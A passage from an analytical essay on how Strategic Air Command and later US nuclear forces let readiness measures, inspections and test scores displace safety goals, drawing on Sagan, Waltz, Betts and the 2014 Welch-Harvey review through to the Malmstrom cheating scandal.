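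For this job, the crew only had to watch and report by radio, but their aircraft came from the airborne alert force, so it carried thermonuclear bombs.

SAC had added the bomber to prevent a false alarm, but it could have caused a very convincing one if it had crashed at Thule and one of its bombs had exploded. The radar link would have gone dead, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, and headquarters would have lost contact with the bomber. All three would have indicated that a Soviet attack had begun.

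On January 21, 1968, a B-52 did crash on the sea ice near the base. One crew member died. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Officials had known for years that armed bombers crashed and that their weapons were not completely safe. National Security Archive (2022) published reports on a B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, except for a single switch still set to "safe". Later that year, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety design, wrote that no one should ever assume that the risk of equipment malfunction was negligible. In 1966 another B-52 crashed in Spain with four bombs on board.

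Some people acted on these warnings. Safety experts who thought it was too easy to arm a bomb had a second switch added to SAC's bombers, so that two crew members had to agree to release a weapon. But according to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters imagined that a crash at Thule could look like an attack. His claim is hard to prove, since people may have raised the possibility without writing it down.

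The relevant measure was the number of armed bombers in the air. Sagan does not report that any officer gained rank or pay from the Thule flights, but SAC as an organization gained a source of warning that it controlled. Sagan thinks SAC wanted this control, which would be a parochial interest, as well as better information. Using an aircraft already flying with the alert force also presumably took less effort than sending an unarmed one.

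Attention substitution explains the start of the mission fairly well. The planners were trying to solve a warning problem, and the bombs were on board because alert bombers always carried them. It does not explain why SAC went on planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises, even after the crash had made the risk obvious and civilian leaders had canceled the airborne alert. Perhaps the planners decided that reliable warning would be worth the risk in a crisis, or perhaps they were attached to having their own means of warning. Sagan does not give their reasons.

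### Old weapons on alert until 1990

Later in 1968, the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission set strict limits on the chance that a weapon would explode in an accident. Engineers at Sandia burned and crushed weapon parts to find out how they failed, and by 1972 they had designed better protection. New bombs with this protection began entering service in 1976. Thousands of older weapons lacked it, and some of them stayed on bombers that were ready to take off.

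William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for some thirty years, described the dispute that followed in a history that the National Security Archive obtained and published. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter stating that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and that the government should refit or retire them. Stevens called the response in Washington "mostly delaying actions". Sandia staff then began showing officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. Some senior officials were furious because they saw the display as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

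The Short-Range Attack Missile, which B-52s carried on alert, was one of the weapons that caused the most concern. In the 1980s an Energy Department panel concluded that attention to safety had waned, and senior officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department took what Stevens called "evasive actions" when asked about the missile. This changed in 1989 and 1990, when Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* reported on the problem. By the end of 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned the missile from alert bombers in peacetime.

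Ignorance cannot explain this delay, because the officials in charge had a written warning in 1974 and Sandia's engineers gave their presentation to thousands of people over the next fifteen years. There was also plenty of evidence of accidents. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents.

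SAC's inspections and spot promotions probably had little to do with the delay either. Spot promotions ended in 1965, and the people who put off the refits worked in Washington. Bomber crews and wing commanders flew with the weapons they were given. A refit would have taken weapons off alert for a time and used money that could have gone to new ones. Some of Sandia's managers opposed it, partly because it would suggest that the laboratory had made mistakes. So the delay protected budgets and reputations, but Stevens's account, as the Archive presents it, doesn't show that any official was rewarded for keeping the old weapons on alert.

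Pride may also have mattered. When Sandia staff presented another safety device to the Air Force, they called it a "goofproofer", and the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. SAC had spent years teaching its people that they must not make mistakes, so they could easily have felt insulted by a device designed to guard against them. Merton saw a similar pride of craft in officials.

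The officials also had reasons to keep the older weapons on alert. No weapon had exploded by accident, the old ones would eventually be replaced, and taking them off alert would have weakened the force at once. Nobody could tell them how large the risk was. A Sandia safety official conceded in Stevens's history that it "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". It is easier to argue from a known number of missiles on alert than from an unknown chance of disaster.

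The officials' views are much less well documented. Most of the evidence about their motives comes from Stevens, who opposed them in the dispute and named people he had clashed with. Many of the reports he cites are still secret. The Archive notes that a complete history would need to include more of the Pentagon's and the military commands' views.

Blair offers a broader explanation, that the perceived need for weapons that were ready to use overrode concern for their safety. This describes the pattern well, but we can't tell from it what the officials involved were thinking. It would be true whether they weighed the risk and accepted it, had come to treat a full alert force as good in itself, or never compared readiness with safety at all.

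The old missiles came off alert soon after a senator and a newspaper drew attention to them, although the engineering case had hardly changed since the 1970s. Senior officials may have given the problem too little thought until then, or they may have avoided it until they no longer could. But the Berlin Wall had fallen in November 1989, and by the time Cheney issued his ban, a bomber on alert was worth much less than it had been in 1974, which could also explain the decision.

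## How security scholars explained these choices, 1993 to 2002

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who described the incidents at Malmstrom and Thule, also tried to explain why such a strict organization took such risks. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched formerly classified archives for occasions when American nuclear weapons had come close to disaster. In his article "The Perils of Proliferation" (1994), he asked whether countries that had recently built the bomb would manage it any better. He revised the article as *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz.

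Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares two theories about dangerous technology. Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are too complex to understand fully and leave no time to correct a mistake. High reliability theorists thought that good design and management could prevent them. Sagan sided with Perrow and added internal politics to the theory. Even if some leaders put safety first, others in the organization may care more about higher output, a bigger unit or their own promotion.

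Goal displacement seems to have played little part in the book's argument. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Brazilian lecture slides outlining the theory, covers conflicting goals, backup systems that create new dangers, and obstacles to learning, but not goal displacement. Sagan does use the term in *More Will Be Worse*, where he says an organization can become "fixated on narrow operational measurements of goals" and lose sight of its larger purpose. He spends one sentence on the idea, treating it as already established, and soon afterwards quotes March and Simon.

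### Limited attention and parochial interest

Sagan lists goal displacement under bounded rationality, along with other habits of organizations that have more information than they can handle. Their members follow standard procedures, settle for the first acceptable option, and look for information only where their training and duties direct them. On this account, goal displacement is attention substitution, because people mean to serve the goal but miss something. The word "fixated" would also describe one of Merton's devoted officials, however.

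The passage from March and Simon describes how people can miss something in plain view. They wrote that an organization's categories become, for its members, "attributes of the world rather than mere conventions". For example, somebody at Strategic Air Command (SAC) had to decide which missiles counted as on alert. Once officers were used to the category, they could easily have seen "on alert" as a fact about a missile, like its weight. They would have had little reason to ask what the category left out, such as whether the crew could launch the missile without permission.

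*More Will Be Worse* treats parochial interests as a separate theme. Sagan describes an organization as a collection of competing units, and points out that a military command can act rationally to protect its size, power or independence while harming the country. Officers can do this without losing sight of the goal, since they may understand what would be best for the country and still prefer what is best for the command.

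The chapter also contains a clear case of gaming, though Sagan uses it to illustrate the dangers of political unrest. In early 1992, a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran the safety systems. Investigators later concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

Internalization is harder to find, but Sagan comes close to it in discussing military culture. He argues that strong socialization can make members worry too much about the organization's reputation and dismiss the opinions of outsiders and internal critics, and may even lead them to cover up mistakes. An officer who covers up a mistake for this reason need not gain anything personally. But caring about an organization's reputation is different from caring about one of its measures, and Sagan does not discuss which mattered more.

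### Bases, submarines and runways

Sagan's best evidence that both explanations can apply to one case concerns SAC's bases. In the mid-1950s, the command planned to fly its bombers to overseas bases around the Soviet Union in a crisis. The plan followed routines from the Second World War, when the Air Force had not faced air attacks on its long-range bomber bases. By the 1950s, a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed the bombers on the ground. Air Force regulations made the bases more vulnerable by requiring SAC to put the buildings on each base close together, which saved money on pipelines, roads and utilities.

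The regulations are a good example of goal displacement. Cheap bases mattered only because they supported a force that could fight, and the savings made that force easier to destroy. This happened without anyone faking a number or valuing pipelines for their own sake. Presumably, the officials who wrote the rules were focused on construction costs and, in peacetime, had little reason to think about anything else.

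Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, then pointed out the danger, and SAC resisted. According to the political scientist Bruce Smith, whom Sagan quotes, its officers feared embarrassment before Congress, damage to their units' morale, and further outside interference. The analysts briefed senior Air Force leaders directly, and SAC changed its plans. Limited attention can explain why the bases were vulnerable before the study, but not why officers opposed the study. Their fears concerned the command's standing and independence, which are parochial interests.

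The Navy's submarine missiles are a more mixed case. Senior naval officers worried that missiles would take money from their traditional programs, and wanted SAC to pay for them. Even submariners, whose part of the Navy stood to grow, showed little enthusiasm, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. This looks like internalization, because the submariners had come to treat one way of helping to defend the country as the purpose of a submarine. The Navy built the missiles only after the program's supporters won the backing of a committee of civilian outsiders.

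Sagan's account of the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is closer to the problem of alert readiness. During the crisis before the Six-Day War, Egypt parked most of its aircraft wing tip to wing tip on the runways, which made them easier to launch in a first strike but easier to destroy. Egyptian fighters patrolled at dawn, when commanders thought an Israeli attack was most likely, and landed at 7:30. The Israelis had observed this routine and attacked at 7:45, when the planes were refueling and the pilots were at breakfast. Egypt had more than twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel but lost nearly all of them within hours.

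The dawn patrol probably started as a sensible response to a real threat. It failed because the Egyptians kept to a timetable that their enemy could learn. Sagan blames routine rather than any unit's self-interest, and nothing in his account suggests that any Egyptian commander gained from keeping the aircraft close together.

### Did leaders simply accept the risk?

Both of Sagan's explanations assume that something went wrong inside the organization. But leaders may have understood that weapons on alert were dangerous and decided that deterrence was worth the danger. In that case, no means had replaced the goal, because safety was one of several aims and leaders chose to accept less of it.

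Sagan's book gives some support to this view. Near the end, Sagan says that political leaders asked the military for the impossible when they demanded weapons that would always work on command and never go off by accident. He adds that the problems he found "were not the product of incompetent organizations". Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage. It suggests that generals who kept weapons ready were responding partly to demands from elected leaders.

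The economist Thomas Schelling went further and argued that a government could use the danger of losing control as a tool. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Neither side wants a nuclear war, but if a crisis could slip out of control, each side has a reason to back down before it does. Katzenstein (2025) recounts in *The Missiles of 1962* that during a dispute over Berlin in 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy to consider using nuclear weapons selectively to frighten the Soviet Union into giving way.

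Schelling's idea does not explain the incidents that Sagan found. A risk can frighten an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, and someone altered the evidence about Malmstrom to hide the risk even from higher American authorities. Thule fits even less well, because a bomb exploding there could have convinced Americans, not Russians, that a war had begun. American leaders may have tolerated such risks to keep forces ready, but they could hardly have used the risks to bargain.

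The three explanations predict different behavior when somebody points out a danger.

| Explanation | What people do when someone points out the danger | What their private papers should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Show surprise, and fix it if the fix is easy | No earlier discussion of the danger |
| Parochial interest | Resist fixes that cost their unit money, control or prestige | Worries about what a fix would cost the unit |
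| Accepted risk | Explain what the risk gains, and keep taking it | A comparison of the danger with the gain |

By this test, the Vandenberg missile launch fits limited attention, since Sagan found that nobody responsible had thought through how it might look to Soviet intelligence. The main difficulty is that the test never really took place. According to *More Will Be Worse*, higher authorities either did not hear about the serious safety problems of October 1962 or did not recognize them. American commanders repeated many of the same dangerous operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973. This shows that they did not learn, but it does not show what they would have done if someone had pointed out the problem.

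The crash at Thule exposed the danger of flying armed bombers over the base. SAC still planned to do so in future crises, so limited attention cannot be the whole explanation. An unarmed SAC bomber would have given the command the same warning, still under its own control. If SAC had rejected such a proposal, neither the value of the warning nor SAC's interest in controlling it would explain why. Sagan does not report that anyone proposed it, so the planners may never have separated the task of watching the base from the aircraft that usually did it.

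Parochial interest fits the case of the old weapons that stayed on alert until 1990 better than the other two explanations do, since officials knew about the problem and tended to avoid questions about it. People who have weighed a risk and accepted it can usually defend their decision, at least to colleagues with security clearances. But the officials may have weighed the risk carefully in papers that are still secret, and avoided questions because they did not want a public argument.

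The Malmstrom officers may have accepted a risk themselves, but the country's leaders did not. Kennedy could not weigh the danger, because someone had altered evidence to conceal it. Katzenstein describes how much Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, feared a war nobody intended, and how much McNamara did not know. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara was so shaken that he had to hold on to the table when he learned that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba, rather than the 10,000 American planners had assumed, and that they had been armed with short-range nuclear weapons.

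Katzenstein also repeats the claim that the launch code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for almost twenty years, even though Kennedy had ordered a more secure system for launching nuclear weapons in 1962. The Air Force has denied this. If the claim is true, somebody met the requirement for a code while making sure that it would not delay a launch. That would be gaming, with the safety rule as the indicator, and a reason to distrust a simple count of how many missiles had locks.

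### Waltz and the incentive to be careful

Waltz, the best-known critic of Sagan's position, thought that the spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. He argued that leaders don't need complicated calculations to avoid nuclear war, because even one who is not especially clever can see that it would be a catastrophe. He applied the same reasoning to accidents, arguing that new nuclear states would look after their weapons because an accidental launch could bring retaliation, and so "they have every incentive to do so". He added that the established nuclear powers had kept control of their weapons even though they started with crude ones and bitter relations.

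*More Will Be Worse* answers that the people who handle a country's weapons have incentives of their own. When something goes wrong, senior officers benefit from blaming a low-level operator, because this clears them of responsibility and is easier than changing a procedure. Operators who know this have a strong reason not to report mistakes, so a government that very much wants safety can still receive misleading reports about it. For Waltz's argument to hold, leaders must strongly want safety, and someone must turn that wish into rewards for officers who report faults.

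Sagan also found a tension in Waltz's position. Waltz thought the superpowers had built far more weapons than deterrence required, and blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan asked why, if fuzzy thinking could lead a government to waste billions of dollars on unnecessary weapons, it could not also lead a military organization to build forces that were easy to destroy.

Waltz could also draw on his earlier theory of international politics, which held that states need not be rational, because those that do well will find imitators and the rest will "fall by the wayside". This can happen among firms. A company that confuses busy staff with good business may go bankrupt, and its rivals can learn from its failure. Sagan replied that for a nuclear state, falling by the wayside means using its nuclear weapons. Nuclear use would be a terrible way to learn, and far too rare to correct everyday habits.

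The absence of any accidental war gives Waltz limited support. Katzenstein mentions the forecaster Nate Silver's assumption that the chance of a large nuclear war is about 0.35 percent a year. If every year is independent, the chance of getting through 40 years without such a war is 0.9965 to the 40th power, or about 87 percent. If the yearly chance were 2 percent, nearly six times as high, it would still be about 45 percent. A peaceful Cold War is therefore about twice as likely under the lower figure, which is some reason to prefer that figure, but far from proof.

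Sagan did not claim to know the yearly chance. He argued that the United States was a hard test for his theory because it had professional armed forces under firm civilian control. If organizational problems occurred even there, he expected them to be worse elsewhere. That expectation is reasonable for countries with weak governments or little money for safety devices. It is less convincing for countries with very small arsenals, which have fewer weapons to lose track of and less reason to keep them ready for launch within minutes.

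Sagan's advice reflected this difference. He thought the United States should share technology that made weapons safer without making them readier to use. But he warned that even this could backfire if it encouraged new nuclear states to think they could safely run large forces on high alert. He preferred that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with few weapons, parts stored away from the missiles and aircraft, and civilians in charge of the warheads. This would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to resist pressure to score well on a readiness measure, because far fewer forces would be kept ready.

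### The case for high reliability

Research on high reliability organizations began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she started it with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They wanted to know how some organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents.

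The theory does not assume that people are perfectly rational. Its supporters believe that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", according to a passage from *The Limits of Safety* quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). Their recommendations include leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and a culture of reliability. They also want people close to a problem to have the authority to act on it, and everyone to learn from near misses.

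If this is right, an organization can protect itself against goal displacement. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe advise managers to look for weak signs of failure and avoid rushing to put unusual events into familiar categories. *High reliability organizations* gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003. NASA managers had dismissed a foam strike during its launch because debris had hit shuttles many times before. People who look for what their categories leave out should be less likely to mistake a good rating for a safe system.

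SAC had several of the recommended features, including constant training, enforced checklists and multiple layers of backup. Members of the armed forces also live somewhat apart from civilian society and accept strict discipline, which should make it easier to teach them safe habits. For these reasons, and because there had been no accidental war or accidental nuclear explosion, *Origens dos acidentes* describes American nuclear weapons as a hard case for Perrow's theory, meaning that high reliability should work there if it works anywhere.

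Sagan thought that each of these features could also cause harm. Backups, such as the bomber over Thule, make a system more complicated, and organizations sometimes add them to enlarge a unit or to look busy after an accident. Strict discipline can make people reluctant to admit mistakes, and SAC's harsh penalties gave its people good reason to stay quiet. The theory requires both discipline and honest reports of near misses, which are hard to combine when the officer who hears the report also controls the reporter's promotion.

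Aircraft carrier crews can notice dangerous shortcuts sooner than nuclear crews because they launch and land planes every day, and everybody on deck can see when something goes wrong. A crew that cuts corners to launch planes faster may learn within a week that this is dangerous. Nuclear crews get no such daily test, so a dangerous shortcut can go unnoticed for a whole career, and their commanders depend more on inspections and counts.

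Engineers have also criticized the theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the theory's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Nancy Leveson is nevertheless more hopeful than Perrow that engineers and managers can make such systems safer, as *High reliability organizations* points out. Perrow's pessimism and the Berkeley group's optimism are therefore not the only positions. The essay also notes that Weick and Sutcliffe say little about making a safety executive independent of production managers, which was one of the arrangements that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model favored.

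### The missile crisis as evidence

Sagan begins his book with a false alarm on October 25, 1962. As Katzenstein retells the story, a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and sounded the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, signaling to pilots that war had started. They had started their engines and were heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

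A supporter of Perrow's theory would say that an alarm meant to protect nuclear weapons nearly launched armed aircraft during the worst crisis of the Cold War. A high reliability theorist would say that a man at the scene saw the mistake and had the sense and authority to correct it. Both descriptions are accurate. The slides call this a catch-22, because the more near misses a researcher finds, the more often the safeguards have worked. Sagan accepted that near misses alone could not decide between the theories.

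According to Katzenstein, he found strong evidence for both theories and chose Perrow's only because organizations actively resisted learning from their mistakes. Looking at whether organizations learn is a better test than counting near misses, because a reliable organization should change after a close call whether luck or good design prevented the disaster. But this test depends on what people did after the crisis, and there is less evidence of that than of the close calls themselves. Some people did learn. For example, safety experts added a second switch to SAC's bombers, which counts against any claim that organizations never learn.

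Most of the incidents are also not cases of goal displacement. A sentry who mistakes a bear for a saboteur has not put a means in place of an end, and neither has a technician who connects the wrong bell. These incidents support Sagan's broad claim that nuclear forces are accident-prone, but they provide very little evidence about whether readiness had replaced safety as a goal.

A false alarm on October 28 comes closer. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Somebody had loaded a test tape simulating an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the two together confused the operators. They should have been told about the satellite, but the station that usually notified them had been reassigned to watch for a Soviet missile test. In seeking better warning of missiles, the military had lost information that would have helped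 its operators recognize a false warning. This looks like attention substitution by a whole organization, although whoever reassigned the station may have known what they were giving up.

Choosing the Cuban missile crisis creates its own problems. The alert was larger and more hurried than any before it, so it shows how the system behaved under extreme strain rather than in routine operation. Historians have also studied those two weeks more closely than almost any others, and a close search of any large organization would turn up mistakes. A researcher would need to search a quiet month just as carefully to show that October 1962 was unusually dangerous.

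Other scholars see the crisis as a success for rational leadership. John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato admire the meetings of Kennedy's advisers as models of open discussion. Katzenstein objects that Kennedy also acted behind his advisers' backs, and that they never agreed in ten days of talks. Even good discussion in the White House could not prevent mistakes at a radar station that none of them was thinking about.

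Katzenstein also criticizes Sagan. He thinks that scholars of organizational failure, like scholars of rational leaders, judge events rational or irrational from a distance and after the fact. He prefers the approach of the psychologist James Blight, who tried to recover what the participants felt before they knew how the crisis would end. The officers at Malmstrom broke a safety rule, but to determine their motive we would need to know what they expected to happen that week. They may have forgotten the rule's purpose, or they may have remembered it and been more afraid of something else.

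### When victory becomes the goal

Sagan also applied his theory to the decision to start a war, where more than safety is at stake. He argued that officers are more likely than civilians to favor preventive war, or attacking a rival before it grows stronger. One of his reasons resembles goal displacement. Officers receive strict operational goals and see victory as defeating the enemy's forces, not necessarily as keeping losses acceptable or having a plan for the peace.

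Several American generals favored such a war in the early 1950s. In 1953 the Air Force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, warned that the country would soon have to trust its survival to "a small group of proven barbarians". In 1954 President Eisenhower, a former general, tried to get a group of officers to treat victory as a means again by asking them to imagine that they had won. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he said, and described a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government and no communications.

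The generals who favored preventive war may have had a clear goal and a different forecast. Anyone who thinks that war is certain and that the enemy is getting stronger has a reason to fight sooner, even without confusing victory with security. Some civilians reached the same conclusion, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Sagan's evidence shows that officers supported preventive war longer than their political leaders did, but not that they had stopped caring what victory was for.

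*The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) examines Brasstacks, an Indian military exercise of 1986 and 1987 that involved an estimated 250,000 troops near the border with Pakistan. Sagan argues that India's army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, designed it to provoke Pakistan into a response that would give India an excuse to destroy its nuclear program. A senior associate of Sundarji's and a fellow general's memoir both support this account, and the memoir adds that the prime minister did not know. If they are right, Sundarji was still trying to protect India, but in his own way and without telling the prime minister, who was supposed to decide. That would make the case one of insubordination rather than goal displacement. Sagan sums up the danger in this article as "parochial interests and routine behaviors" and does not treat goal displacement as a separate category.

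In a 2000 article, *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, considered and answered a series of reasons to doubt that governments can use military force to achieve political aims. One was goal displacement, for which he cited Merton and Selznick. Military organizations exist to serve policy, but their means can become ends. His example was the attrition ratio in Vietnam, the number of enemy soldiers killed for each soldier lost.

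The American command hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, but the kill ratio does not measure this. If an army loses 5,000 soldiers in a year and kills 50,000, its ratio is ten to one. But if the enemy recruits 60,000 that year, it ends the year with 10,000 more soldiers than it started with. The ratio also does not measure how much loss each side will tolerate. A government that minds losing 5,000 soldiers more than its enemy minds losing 50,000 may well give up first.

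The measure has these faults even if every figure is reported honestly. The false body counts that Campbell described added gaming to them. Commanders who counted dead civilians as fighters knew, or could have known, that this was not winning the war. A general who sincerely believed in attrition is harder to classify. He watched the ratio because he thought it led to victory, so he had not forgotten the goal but was wrong about how to reach it. His case would become goal displacement if he kept pursuing a good ratio after he had reason to know that the enemy was replacing its losses.

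Betts did not think goal displacement was the main cause of the American defeat. This seems right, since commanders would have learned sooner from a better measure that they were not winning, but it would not have weakened North Vietnam's determination or given the commanders another way to win. At most, the ratio may have delayed Washington in facing the problem.

He also replied that organizations can be wiser than individuals, a view close to that of the high reliability theorists. Routines can preserve lessons that the people following them have never had to learn themselves. The officers at Malmstrom set aside a rule, perhaps because they thought the situation required it, and the country would have been safer if they had followed it without thinking.

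## Inspections and tests in US nuclear forces, 2007 to 2026

In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The Air Force lost track of them for 36 hours. In March 2008, it discovered that it had sent nuclear components to Taiwan by mistake about a year and a half earlier. That June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general.

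The Air Force had broken up Strategic Air Command in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), the pilots who ran the service saw it as a flying organization and treated its nuclear missiles as an unwanted liability. The safety rules still existed in 2007, but if this account is right, few senior people were paying attention to them.

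The Air Force responded by creating a new command for its bombers and missiles and adding many more inspections. These changes helped at first. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the nuclear forces in 2010 and found that the Air Force had restored high standards of discipline. But according to the board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013), the task force also thought that some practices meant to keep the force professional had begun to do harm.

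### "Inspection is the mission"

In 2014, after investigators found cheating on tests in both the Air Force and the Navy, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, and John Harvey, a retired admiral, led the independent review. Their team visited all the Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States and three sites in Europe, and listened to people of every rank. In their review for the Department of Defense (2014), they concluded that a system of inspections meant to support the mission had degenerated into "inspection is the mission".

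Some units described their daily work to the team by listing what inspectors would check. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and preparatory exercises, which took more than 100 days. A unit in Washington State that maintained submarine missiles recorded 100 inspections by outsiders in a year. The Defense Science Board had described 60 inspectors visiting a remote unit of 135 people. Inspectors outnumbered the people doing the work three to one in the cramped trailer where the unit serviced its bombs.

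A failed inspection could have serious consequences for a commander, and one person's mistake could make a whole wing or submarine fail. So commanders responded to each finding with a new procedure to prevent the mistake from happening again. The procedures left less time for training, so people made more mistakes, which led to more inspections. This is much like the loop that March and Simon drew from Merton's theory.

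Headquarters could easily miss the problem because its indicators looked good. People worked longer hours to keep the required number of missiles on alert and submarines on patrol. Briefing charts often showed staffing at 100 percent, but in one case that the team called typical, a unit had only 40 percent of its authorized experienced technicians and 140 percent of its authorized apprentices.

Most of the team's evidence is what people said in these meetings. The review doesn't report how many held each view, and people who dislike inspections may exaggerate the harm inspections do. The counts of inspections are better evidence, but only of how much time inspections took, not of whether the weapons became less safe. The team's warning that small-scale perfectionism creates large-scale risk is a plausible forecast that no accident had yet confirmed.

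Inspections also found real dangers. In 2013 the missile wing at Malmstrom failed a safety and security inspection because its guards could not quickly retake a missile silo from mock attackers, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014). The Air Force then expanded the guards' training. Like LeMay's simulated attack on Dayton, this exercise imitated the real task, so guards could do well in it only if they could do the job.

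Welch and Harvey had doubts even about exercises like this one. The mock attackers knew everything about the defenses, and officials turned each weakness the attackers found into a new requirement without asking how likely such an attack was. The missile force was required to send out so many guards that it could not comply, and its superiors had waived the requirement for years.

### The personnel reliability program

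The Personnel Reliability Program is supposed to help commanders decide whether people with access to nuclear weapons are fit for the work. To decide well, commanders need to know these people well enough to notice, for example, that someone has money trouble or a marriage in crisis. Inspectors could not easily check this knowledge, so they searched medical files for errors, sometimes going back many years, and units worked to make the files perfect. The Defense Science Board reported that inspectors at one base recorded a major finding because some identification stickers measured 1.5 inches instead of 2.

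Units suspended people from nuclear duty for visiting an off-base dentist, even for a routine filling. Returning to work could take three to five days, even though the visit had revealed nothing of concern. Some of the most conscientious people went without treatment they needed because they did not want to let their team down. Others got out of unpleasant duties by saying they were stressed, which people in the force called "playing the card". As a result, commanders could tell less from a clean file or a suspension about who was fit for duty.

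The Pentagon had already relaxed the rules. By 2013, inspectors were supposed to look back no more than five years, and a unit recertifying someone had to look back only to the last certification. By the time of the 2014 review, the Pentagon's directive had dropped most of the excess requirements. Yet Welch and Harvey found no commander who had ordered an end to the old practices. Most admitted that they kept the practices as a defense against inspectors, not because they learned anything useful about their people that way.

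The admission is good evidence of the commanders' motives because it reflects badly on them. They were gaming the inspections, probably from fear as much as ambition, like the anxious officials Blau observed. They still remembered what the program was for and had not come to value perfect files for their own sake.

Commanders still had reason to fear a bad inspection after the rules were relaxed. The Defense Science Board heard that inspectors went on examining files from before the last certification, so a commander who stopped checking them would have taken a risk. This differs from the test suggested for the employment office, where managers stop rewarding a count and see who carries on. The survival of the old practices therefore does not show that anyone believed in them. Welch and Harvey also thought that too many leaders liked the procedures because they did not have to make the decisions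 themselves. Officials had tried to reform the program several times over more than 15 years, and each improvement was short-lived.

Strategic Air Command had tended to put readiness before safety. After 2007 the Air Force measured compliance with safety rules very closely, but keeping the records took time from the mission without making people's fitness any easier to judge. This case also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with keeping perfect records as the measured task and knowing one's people as the unmeasured one, although both were supposed to serve safety.

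### Test scores at Malmstrom

Two missile officers staff an underground launch control center for a 24-hour shift, called an alert, and are responsible for ten missiles. At Malmstrom, officers usually did eight alerts a month. They also took three written tests a month, of about 30 questions each, on subjects such as launch codes and war orders. The pass mark was 90 percent. But commanders pressed for 100 percent and sometimes used the scores alone to decide whom to promote, as Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James told reporters in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014).

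Promotion to instructor was attractive partly because instructors did only two alerts a month. According to the Department of Defense review, missile officers tried to excel at their duties so they could spend less time on them.

A perfect record is much harder to achieve than a pass. An officer with a 98 percent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, will pass more than 99 percent of tests but will get perfect scores on all three in only about one month in six. Even well-prepared officers therefore had a reason to want the answers, and honest ones risked looking worse than colleagues who cheated.

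The Air Force discovered the cheating when investigators looking into illegal drugs searched the phones of Malmstrom officers and found test material. Four officers, three of whom were also under investigation for drugs, were at the center of a group that had shared answers by text message and photograph from November 2011 to November 2013. One photograph showed a classified answer.

Accounts of the scandal give different totals because they count different things. Air Force Global Strike Command gave the first total, 34, in January 2014, and the other figures come from the March briefing.

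| Officers | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 34 | Those the Air Force first suspended, in January 2014 |
| 92 | Those under investigation later that month |
| 79 | Those who had cheated or kept quiet about it, according to the investigation led by Lieutenant General Mike Holmes |
| 100 | Everyone implicated by late March |
| 91 | Those among the 100 whose cases went to their commanders |

Holmes's team reviewed 88 cases and found inadequate evidence in nine, leaving 79. Investigators continued to move cases between offices after the team finished. By late March they had kept nine of the 100 cases, mostly for mishandling classified information, and passed 91 to commanders. The Air Force also removed nine leaders at Malmstrom who had not cheated but had failed to supervise those who did. The wing commander resigned.

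Of the 79 officers, 28 had both sent and received answers, four had only sent them, and nine had asked for answers and got them, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. Another 30 had received test information, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing. The 79 made up about two-fifths of Malmstrom's launch officers, who numbered roughly 190 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*.

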